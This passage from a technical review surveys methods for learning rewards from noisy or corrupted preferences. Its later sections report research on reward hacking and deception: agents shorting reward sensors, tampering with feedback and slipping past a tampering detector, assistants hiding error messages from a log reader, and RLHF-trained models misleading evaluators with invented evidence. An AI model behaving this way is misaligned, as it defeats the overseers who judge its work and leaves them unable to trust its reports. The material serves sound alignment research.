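where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $m$ is the number of rewards to learn and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The error vanishes with more data only if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$, so the theorem doesn't promise the right answer when a constant 10 per cent of labels are wrong. It also doesn't show that the error terms help. The proof sets the penalty so high that every $\delta_i$ comes out as zero, so the same bound holds for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with bounded rewards.

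The evidence for R3M is therefore experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on preferences derived from the true rewards, with ten runs per setting. They tested three kinds of error at three levels each: judges who chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, judges who gave too much weight to the end of a clip, and judges who got the clearest pairs wrong. R3M averaged higher than the standard loss in 26 of the 27 settings, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

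R3M's gains were largest with Bradley–Terry errors. At the middle noise level, it raised Ant's return from 67 to 85 per cent of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved, and Hopper's from 41 to 65 per cent. Both losses performed poorly when a quarter of the labels were wrong and all the errors fell on the clearest pairs. Across the three robots, the standard loss reached 8 to 21 per cent of the true-reward agent's return, and R3M reached 16 to 26 per cent.

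### Losses that cancel random flips

The shape of the loss function can also protect against random flips. Let $z$ be the fitted gap in favour of the recorded choice. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

for some constant $K$. If each label has a probability $e$ of being reversed, the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

If the loss is symmetric and each label is flipped with probability $e$, the expected loss on noisy labels is the expected loss on clean labels multiplied by $1-2e$, plus a constant. As long as $e$ is below one half, the reward model that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean loss, and the learner doesn't need to know $e$. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models.

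The usual Bradley–Terry loss isn't symmetric, because its values for the two possible labels add up to 3.1 at a gap of 3 and to 10 at a gap of 10. For the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$, they always add up to 1. The sigmoid loss also flattens out when the model strongly disagrees with a label, so in effect it is a gradual version of RIME's filter. A label that contradicts a gap of 3 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.045, compared with 0.95 under the Bradley–Terry loss.

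Nishimori and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the reward was the value of the digit. They trained on 10,000 pairs and measured how often the reward model picked the larger digit in new pairs.

| Labels reversed | Bradley–Terry loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

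With unlimited data, randomly flipped labels wouldn't change the order learned by the Bradley–Terry loss either. Its poor results probably come from memorising wrong labels, since the network trained on the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times. The sigmoid loss puts much less pressure on the network to fit them. In a language-model test with 40 per cent of labels reversed, the sigmoid loss also raised the win rate against reference responses from 55.5 to 60.7 per cent.

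But rewards fitted with symmetric losses show only which option is better, not by how much. If 55 per cent of judges prefer A to B, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, just as it does if 99 per cent prefer A. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough to improve on the original policy when the agent makes a single choice. However, the order isn't enough to choose the best gamble, as the earlier example with prizes of 0, 1 and 10 showed.

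The proof also requires the error rate to be the same for every pair of responses, but Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real judges probably make more mistakes when the two responses are similar.

### Voting on reward functions

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the reward functions a neural network can represent and uses preferences to rule some out. Discarding every function that disagrees with even one preference label is safe only if all the labels are correct, because a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the true reward function.

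The method avoids this by considering labels in batches:

1. Find 16 reward functions that are still in the running.
2. Use them to plan behaviour, and ask the judge about ten pairs of clips on which they disagree.
3. Let each label cast one vote for every reward function that agrees with it.
4. Discard the functions with too few votes, and repeat.

If the designer allows for 20 per cent errors, the method keeps a reward function only if it agrees with at least eight of the ten labels in each batch. The method therefore always keeps the true reward function, provided that no batch contains more than two wrong labels. This guarantee holds regardless of which labels are wrong or why, so it covers errors that follow a pattern.

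Xie and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE's reward-learning method on three simulated control tasks, with five runs each. The table shows the true reward earned with correct labels and with 30 per cent of labels reversed.

| Task | PEBBLE-style, 0% | Batch cutting, 0% | PEBBLE-style, 30% | Batch cutting, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walker | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
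| Humanoid | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

Batch cutting lost much less to the errors, but the test favoured it. Xie and colleagues set its tolerance to the true error rate and reversed labels within each batch, which kept the number of errors close to what the method allowed. If a judge instead erred independently on 20 per cent of pairs, about a third of batches of ten would contain three or more errors, exceeding the two that a 20 per cent tolerance allows. The true reward function would have only a 2 per cent chance of surviving ten such batches.

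In practice, some other function that leads to good behaviour may survive, but setting the tolerance too high is safer than setting it too low. In a test on Walker with 20 per cent errors, a tolerance of 30 per cent had little effect on performance, while a tolerance of zero reduced it a lot. A higher tolerance probably requires more labels, because each batch rules out fewer functions. The test didn't include RIME, so it doesn't show which method is better.

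### Trimming and similarity

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can also have a guarantee against deliberate corruption. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) assume that an adversary has seen the data and changed up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it by reversing labels or altering trajectories. Their method fits a reward function to whichever $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of the comparisons gives the best fit. It then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data.

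The expected return that corruption can take away depends on how thoroughly the data cover the possible behaviours. With the best coverage, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker coverage conditions, it grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. In the last case, halving the loss requires cutting the corruption to a sixteenth. Collecting more data doesn't remove the loss if the same fraction is corrupt. The proofs assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features and that the learner knows $\varepsilon$.

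Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, discard the pairings and put every trajectory that won its comparison into one set and every loser into another. A neural network learns to summarise each set as a list of numbers so that the two summaries are far apart. The agent's reward is the similarity between its behaviour and the summary of the winners. A few bad trajectories in the winning set have little effect because they don't resemble the others.

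The researchers tested this on six tasks with existing preference labels, reversing up to 40 per cent of the labels. When they reversed 20 per cent on one Hopper dataset, the similarity method's score fell from 85 to 83, while the score of an agent with a Bradley–Terry reward model fell from 74 to 50. Across all tasks and error rates, the similarity method beat the Bradley–Terry agent in 16 of 24 comparisons. But on another Hopper dataset, with many expert trajectories and no added errors, it scored 80 and the Bradley–Terry agent scored 90. Rajaram and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement for Bradley–Terry models when the labels are good.

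### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these experiments reversed labels at random. In January 2026, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the chance of an error depends on the clips being compared. They used several kinds of noise:

- **Similarity noise** reverses labels on pairs of clips that are alike. The researchers measured this either from the robot's states and actions or from a neural network's compressed description of them.
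- **Magnitude noise** depends on how much the clips differ in some physical quantity, such as the torque on the robot's joints.
- **Margin noise** reverses labels on the pairs to which the current reward model gives the closest values.
- **Hybrid noise** combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise.
- **Adversarial noise** reverses the labels for which the wrong answer best matches the reward model's current prediction.

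Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other learners that have no filter, at error rates from 10 to 40 per cent. The table shows returns, averaged over five runs, on HalfCheetah, the running robot on which RIME had shown no advantage before.

| Noise | Learner | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Random flips | PEBBLE | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
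| Margin | RIME | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Margin | PEBBLE | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
| Similarity and margin | RIME | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Similarity and margin | PEBBLE | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

RIME and PEBBLE did about equally well with random flips. With hybrid noise, RIME did worse at every error rate and learned nothing at 40 per cent, while PEBBLE did slightly better than with random flips.

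A likely explanation is that RIME uses the reward model's own predictions to decide which labels are wrong. If the model gives each of two clips a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a wrong label has a loss of 0.69. This is below a threshold of 2.35, so the filter keeps the label. If many similar pairs are mislabelled in the same way, the model learns to favour the worse clip. Once it gives that clip a 95 per cent chance, a correct label has a loss of 3.0, and the filter discards it if the threshold is still 2.35. At 99.95 per cent, the loss is 7.6 and RIME reverses the correct label, which creates another error. PEBBLE would have kept the correct label and learned from it.

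The same risk applies to any method that gives less weight to surprising labels. The sigmoid loss gives almost no weight to a correct label when the model is confident of the opposite, and trimming drops the labels that fit worst. In R3M, such a label still contributes a gradient of magnitude $\lambda$, so the model may recover more easily. Li and colleagues tested none of these methods.

HalfCheetah was also RIME's worst case among the three walking and running robots. Each robot had 28 settings, which combined seven kinds of feature-dependent noise (the list above without adversarial noise, counting both measures of similarity) with four error rates. PEBBLE had a higher average return than RIME in 18 of these settings on HalfCheetah, 8 on Walker and 4 on Quadruped. The paper reports that learners without a filter beat RIME in most settings, but that result compares RIME with the best of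 three rivals in each setting.

Even where RIME stayed ahead, patterned noise could remove most of its advantage. On Quadruped with 10 per cent random flips, RIME's return was 575 and PEBBLE's was 268. With the hybrid of similarity and margin noise, the returns were 326 and 308. But on Button Press, a robot-arm task, RIME kept a clear lead under the same hybrid noise at an error rate of 20 per cent, with a return of 3,053 against PEBBLE's 1,282.

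Some error patterns are easier to handle than random flips. On Button Press with 40 per cent errors, RIME scored 2,907 with magnitude noise and 1,238 with random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can learn to recognise magnitude errors because they all involve the same visible feature. Adversarial noise, which they designed to get past the filter, was usually harmful but did less damage than random flips on Walker at every error rate. This may be because a wrong label changes the model little if it matches what the model already predicts.

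Margin noise is probably harsher than most real mistakes. Like Wu's reversal, it makes the labels of the closest pairs misleading rather than random. It also depends on the reward model's current predictions, which a human judge doesn't see.

Li and colleagues also tested a more natural source of errors by using models that interpret images to compare pictures from two tasks. In CartPole, the smallest model was wrong on about 46 per cent of pairs, mostly when the images were similar. An agent trained on its preferences reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for the same rate of random flips (closer to zero is better). In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, every agent failed with either kind of error. Sometimes the image model failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal.

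### What to find out about the noise

A designer who knows which pairs are likely to have wrong labels may not need a sophisticated filter. On Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues dropped the most similar pairs, up to the known error rate, and consistently did better than RIME alone. Dropping half of all pairs, without using the known rate, helped at error rates of 30 and 40 per cent. Both approaches required knowing that similarity was causing the errors.

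The overall error rate is the easiest thing to measure, by having an expert carefully relabel a random sample of pairs. With 200 pairs and a true error rate of 20 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Batch cutting and trimming both require this estimate. For batch cutting, the designer should also allow for batches with more errors than average.

The same sample can show where the errors fall, although comparing different kinds of pairs takes more labels. If the errors fall mostly on close pairs and the judge is only guessing, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be good enough, as the reward models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggest. If the errors are spread evenly, RIME or a symmetric loss is reasonable, but a symmetric loss is a poor choice if the agent has to weigh risks. If there are only a few large errors, R3M fits better.

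The source of the apparent errors also matters. If one group of judges prefers speed and another prefers stability, a filter may treat the smaller group's labels as mistakes. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train several reward models on the same data and use a network to weight them for each trajectory. On simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, they report better predictions and more reliable policies than with a single reward model.

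A designer who uses a filter can check it by asking an expert to relabel some of the comparisons it kept, dropped and reversed. If the dropped labels are correct about as often as the kept ones, the filter is discarding data without making the labels more accurate. If most of the reversed labels were originally correct, it is adding errors.

None of these methods can recover the intended reward from preferences alone if most of the labels contradict it, as 60 per cent did in one of the pen-handling datasets that Yang and colleagues checked. A filter that worked perfectly as designed would keep those contradictory labels and remove the other 40 per cent.

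## Do preferences help when the reward is systematically wrong?

Preferences help against a systematic error only if they come from a source the error doesn't affect. A numerical evaluation from that source can usually help as well. Repeating a measurement or filtering out odd labels works on random errors but not on systematic ones, because a systematic error makes the measurements wrong in the same way every time.

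### A reward sensor that fails in the shower

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. A robot that maximises the reward it observes will stay in the shower and do no cleaning.

They model this as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but two more elements describe the reward. The true reward function $R$ gives what the designer wants, and the corruption function $C$ determines what the agent sees instead:

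$$R_{\text{obs}}(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

$C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent learns only from $R_{\text{obs}}$, but its performance depends on $R$.

The model also covers badly designed rewards. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. This earned it a high score, but it lost every race. The score was wrong in the same places every time, even though the sensor worked perfectly.

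### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues first ask what an agent can learn if it knows nothing about the corruption. Suppose the robot can stay in the kitchen or the shower, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same sensor readings could then come from either of two opposite worlds.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in world 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
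| True reward in world 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The sensor is wrong in the shower in world 1 and in the kitchen in world 2. Each true reward in world 2 is 1 minus the true reward in world 1, so whatever the robot does for ten steps, its true returns in the two worlds add up to 10.

Staying in the kitchen is best in world 1 but loses 8 in world 2, compared with the best policy there. Staying in the shower loses 8 in world 1. Dividing the time equally loses 4 in both. No policy can guarantee a loss smaller than 4, because the losses in the two worlds always add up to 8.

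The general proof uses the same reversal. For any reward function $R$ and corruption $C$, define

$$R^-(s) = 1 - R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The agent then observes $C^-_s(1-R(s)) = C_s(R(s))$, the same reward as before, so it can't tell the two worlds apart. Its true returns in the two worlds add up to the number of steps. If every reward function and every corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

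### The same reversal for comparisons

Everitt and colleagues prove this for numerical rewards, but the argument also applies to comparisons. Suppose any recorded answer may be the reverse of the correct one. If the shower is recorded as better than the kitchen, either the shower is better and the records are right, or the kitchen is better and the records are reversed.

By the same argument, the bound of one half also holds for a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the true return $R(\tau)$ of every $t$-step trajectory is replaced with $t - R(\tau)$, all the differences between returns change sign, so a judge who preferred trajectory A to trajectory B with probability $p$ now prefers it with probability $1-p$. Reversing every recorded answer brings the probability back to $p$. The original world and the one with both changes therefore produce the same data, however many comparisons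 the agent collects, and any policy's returns in the two worlds add up to $t$.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made a closely related argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a learner that tries to work out what a person wants from the person's choices. Anything a person does to pursue one goal could also come from a person who has the opposite goal and always acts against it. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because the two are about equally simple. So the learner has to assume something about how choices relate to goals.

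The usual assumption about preferences is that most labels are right. That rules out a complete reversal, but not an error about a single room, such as the shower. Suppose the robot compares every pair of 100 rooms, and the shower is the worst room but always comes out best. Only the 99 pairs that include the shower have wrong labels, out of 4,950. Random errors at that rate of 2 per cent would do little harm, but these errors send the robot to the worst room. A filter for suspect labels wouldn't catch them, because a reward model that puts the shower first fits every label.

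### Preferences derived from the faulty sensor

Comparing the faulty sensor's scores doesn't remove the fault. Suppose the robot has ten minutes and spends $k$ of them in the shower and the rest in the kitchen. In world 1, its true return is $8 - 0.8k$, but the sensor records $8 + 0.2k$. Each extra minute in the shower therefore lowers the true return but raises the run's rank under the sensor's scores. More comparisons only strengthen a Bradley–Terry model's ranking of the shower as best.

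Knowing that few states are corrupt isn't enough to fix this. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can reach every state, stay in any state and find high rewards in many states. They construct problems in which at most two states are corrupt, but an agent that knows this and tries to maximise the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum reward of 1. The agent can learn a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no way to check whether a high reward is corrupt.

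### Learning about a state from outside it

Everitt and colleagues' solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile.

Their simplest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. A corrupt state may give false information about either state, while an uncorrupted state gives only true information. In the table, (0, 1) means that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1.

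| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, unknown) | (unknown, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the feedback from both states matches, so the agent can rule out every other answer for the same reason.

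If the shower is worth 1 when judged from the shower but 0 when judged from the kitchen, the agent can't tell which value is wrong. A third judgment, from the hallway, gives one of those values a majority.

In general, let $q$ be the largest number of corrupt states. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from

- at least one state that is known to be safe, or
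- more than $2q$ states.

In the second case, at most $q$ views are wrong, so more than $q$ are right and the majority gives the true reward. If every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can reach every state from every other, it learns the reward function in finite expected time. An agent that maximises expected true reward then loses almost nothing per step in the long run.

None of this requires comparisons. Suppose the kitchen scores 0.8 and the shower 0 from the kitchen and hallway views, while from the shower view they score 0.8 and 1. The kitchen wins in two of the three views whether or not the scores are converted to comparisons, but the scores also show how much better it is.

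### When a judge is an outside observer

A person who watches a recording of the robot can be the safe observer that the theorem requires. If water damages the reward sensor but not the camera, the person sees the robot standing idle in the shower and prefers the run in which it cleaned the kitchen. But numerical ratings of the two runs, such as 0 and 8, would give the same benefit.

More judges don't necessarily provide more independent observations. If five people watch through the same broken camera, they all see the same false picture, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

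In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested preferences from a safe source on a problem much like the shower. An agent must water all the tomatoes in a small grid, but one square contains a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. An agent trained on the faulty reward goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

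The method keeps the faulty reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a judge compares trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a reference policy, which needn't be good. If the faulty reward ranks a pair the same way as the judge, training discourages any correction. If the rankings differ, training favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

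Suppose the robot's sensor shows 1 in the shower, 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.3 in the hallway, and the reference policy stays in the hallway. A single comparison shows that the hallway is better than the shower, so the method lowers the shower's reward below 0.3, and the robot moves to the kitchen. However, if the bedroom is the best place to clean but the sensor shows only 0.1 there, the robot may never learn this. The judge prefers the kitchen to the hallway, which matches the sensor's readings, so nothing prompts a further correction.

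The researchers tested the method on the tomato grid and on simulations of traffic control, insulin treatment and pandemic policy. After two rounds of corrections, it did better than all the alternatives in every task except traffic control, where it tied with learning a reward from preferences alone. Each result is an average of three runs. The preferences came from an ideal outside observer, a program with access to the true reward. The experiment didn't include numerical ratings from the same program, so it doesn't show that comparisons were necessary.

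### Feedback that the agent can change

Some agents can interfere with their own feedback, for instance by pressing a button that raises every score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with numerical feedback alone. A supervisor gives each proposed action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

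Suppose the supervisor gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action | True approval | Average score if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average score if it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

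In the last column, the tampering adds 5 to both averages, so working keeps its true lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that any such offset cancels out of the average policy update. Asking the supervisor to compare two proposed actions would also cancel the offset, because the tampering would add it to both sides of the comparison.

They tested the method in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. The table shows averages over two runs.

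| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that maximises only its next approval score has no incentive to seek out later opportunities to tamper, though it still takes those it comes across. Asking about a separate action removed most of the remaining tampering. Using a trained detector to penalise tampering didn't work. That agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

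The proof assumes that tampering changes all scores equally. If it adds 10 only to the scores for questions about tampering, the average score for tampering in the example is 5, against 1 for working, and the method fails. The method would still work if the agent tampered less than a tenth of the time, because the average bonus would then be below 1. The proof also requires accurate approval, which may be hard to give for an action that the supervisor never sees carried out. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor.

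### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge may be unreliable when the agent's actions affect what the judge can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can use a setting that hides error messages. If the log then shows nothing, the person can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it.

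Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. If the person thinks only 10 per cent of silent logs hide a failure, they will value a silent log at −0.6.

| Behaviour | True average value | Average value as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
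| Don't install | 0 | −0.6 |

An assistant trained on preferences based on the log therefore learns to hide its errors. Hiding them stops being rewarded only if the person believes that more than five-sixths of the logs that show no errors conceal a failure. More comparisons don't help, because they only measure more precisely how good each log looks. A person who gave the logs numerical scores would make the same mistake.

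Distrust can also lead an assistant to do unwanted work. If a successful installation leaves no message and the person judging it suspects that silence means no attempt, the assistant may produce a long, unwanted log just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they use the term "deceptive inflation" for making results look better than they are. They prove that if the judge always sees the same thing whenever a given state occurs, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of the two, compared with a truly optimal policy.

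One remedy is to tell the learner what the judge can see and what the judge believes about the rest. In four small tests where the standard method chose the wrong behaviour, a learner with this information chose correctly in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. This remedy requires knowing the judge's beliefs, and even then some uncertainty can remain. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the learner cannot tell from any number of comparisons whether the judge minds them being switched off.

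People can also miss errors that are in plain view. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model learned from people's preferences between chatbot responses. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. They approved 9.4 percentage points more of the trained model's answers than of the original model's, though the trained model was hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of its answers before training and 70.2 per cent after. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

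A second experiment, on programming, had a similar result with a numerical reward instead of preferences. The reward was 1 if a program passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. In both experiments, training rewarded outputs that passed a quick check, whether or not they were correct.

A majority vote doesn't remove biases that most judges share. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery among the features that reward models learn to favour because they tend to appear in the responses people prefer.

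### Errors that the reward model adds

Even correct preferences from a judge who sees everything can produce a faulty reward, because the reward model has to extrapolate to behaviour that the judge hasn't compared. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the model scores too highly.

In the tomato grid, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a reward model from preferences alone. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the better trajectory visited more tomatoes, and the model learned to reward every step onto a tomato square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The agent therefore stayed on one tomato. Performance rose and fell as more preferences arrived, since a small change in the reward model could change the agent's behaviour completely.

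Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), address two parts of this problem in simulated robots. With few labels, the reward model becomes too confident about the pairs it has seen, so they train it as if each label had a small chance of being wrong. This limits how far apart the model can score two clips, just as real label flips do. The agent then also overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried, so they keep the policy close to actions that look good in its recorded experience. On six tasks with error-free simulated preferences, their agents averaged 94 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 53 per cent for PEBBLE, the method they built on. Since the labels were correct, the improvement comes from handling the learner's own errors better. Neither change would help if the judge consistently preferred the wrong behaviour.

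### When nobody can check from outside

If no safe observer is available, an agent can still limit the damage by not pursuing the highest reward. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If $q$ of the $n$ states are corrupt, their guarantee is strongest when the threshold is $1-\sqrt{q/n}$.

With one corrupt state among 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common enough for at least 32 states to reach it. The chance of picking the corrupt state is then at most about 3 per cent, and the agent's average true reward is at least 0.94. An agent that always went to the state with the highest observed reward could get a true reward of zero.

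This method needs no preferences, though a ranking of the states would be enough to pick out the top 32. It protects the robot because there are many good alternatives to the corrupt state. If the shower and the kitchen were the only two places with a high observed reward, the robot would still choose the shower half the time.

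## Are comparisons more reliable than scores in training language models?

Whether comparisons are more reliable than scores depends on the task. When a response has to meet explicit requirements, model judges are more reliable if they score it than if they compare it with another, because comparing draws their attention to style. In training on long reports and images, comparisons gave better results than plain scores, though partly because the scores were used poorly.

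### How a language model receives rewards

A language model is a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a complete response is a trajectory. The reward usually applies to the whole response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three sources of reward: a program that checks the response, a language model that scores it against a rubric, and a reward model fitted to preferences. Those preferences may come from people or a model judge. A judge can also compare responses during training, without a reward model.

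### Judges that score and judges that compare

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge pairs of chatbot responses in two ways: by comparing them directly and by scoring each one separately from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35 per cent of verdicts when the judges compared responses directly, but only 9 per cent when they scored them separately.

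Scores might be too coarse to reflect small changes, so a second test used formatting instructions that a program could check. When both responses followed every instruction, judges gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs. When the same judges compared responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons, although the prompt offered that option. But the scores did reflect real faults. When one response broke an instruction and also sounded assertive, judges still identified the better response about as often as before by scoring, but much less often by comparing. Tone may be the most visible difference between two responses that meet the requirements almost equally well.

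The judges in this study had 3 to 72 billion parameters and are much less capable than current models, so the exact rates may not hold for newer judges.

Comparisons can also be inconsistent from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for that pair. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the response shown first in 21 of the 29 pairs. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores above 9 out of 10 on both sides, so the judges often had little difference to find.

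In this experiment, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts to match the 50-run majority 95 per cent of the time. Three would have been enough if every pair had the average rate of inconsistency. The extra verdicts are needed for pairs where the votes split almost evenly.

A judge that scores one response at a time can't favour the first of two, as a judge that compares them can. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of judge on the same 22,000 preference pairs, rewarding the scoring judge when it gave the better response the higher score. It did better than the comparing judge on position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. The scoring judge learned entirely from preferences, so comparisons can be good training data for a judge that gives scores.

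### Small differences within a group

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a judge scores four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04 produce the same advantages, even if the differences of 0.01 are only noise. In a group of two, the higher score always gets an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1. As *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out, only the order of the two scores then matters, so GRPO with groups of two already turns scores into comparisons.

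In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this magnification for making their image generators' pictures oversaturated or unnaturally dark during GRPO training, even as the scores kept rising. To fix this, they replaced each image's score with its win rate against the other images in its group.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any difference in spread between win rates and scores, which counts against the argument that win rates help because they are more spread out. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however similar the images are. The resulting advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for any four evenly spaced scores.

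Win rates change the spacing between advantages. In a group of eight, raw scores give an image that scores far above seven equal ones an advantage of 2.65. Win rates give the top image in a strict ranking of eight an advantage of 1.53, so a single outlying score has less influence.

The table shows the results on a benchmark of how well images match their prompts.

| Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
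| No further training | 61.30 |
| Scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares images | 69.46 |

Converting the scores to win rates raised the result by only 0.7 points, though it substantially reduced the drift towards dark images. The other 5.1 points came when a comparing judge replaced the scoring one. The two judges were different models, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of a better judge.

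Wang and colleagues also reversed 10 per cent of the comparisons at random, which lowered the result from 69.46 to 67.92. Each image took part in seven comparisons, so some of the errors cancelled out. They didn't add matching noise to the scores.

### One judge, several kinds of reward

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write long research reports, using the same judge for every kind of reward. The model wrote eight reports for each prompt. In the tournament version, the judge picked winners from small groups of reports, then compared the winners with each other. A report earned a point for each win.

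The table shows scores on a report-writing benchmark after one and two passes through the training data. The untrained model scored 32.1.

| Reward | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores for separate criteria, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
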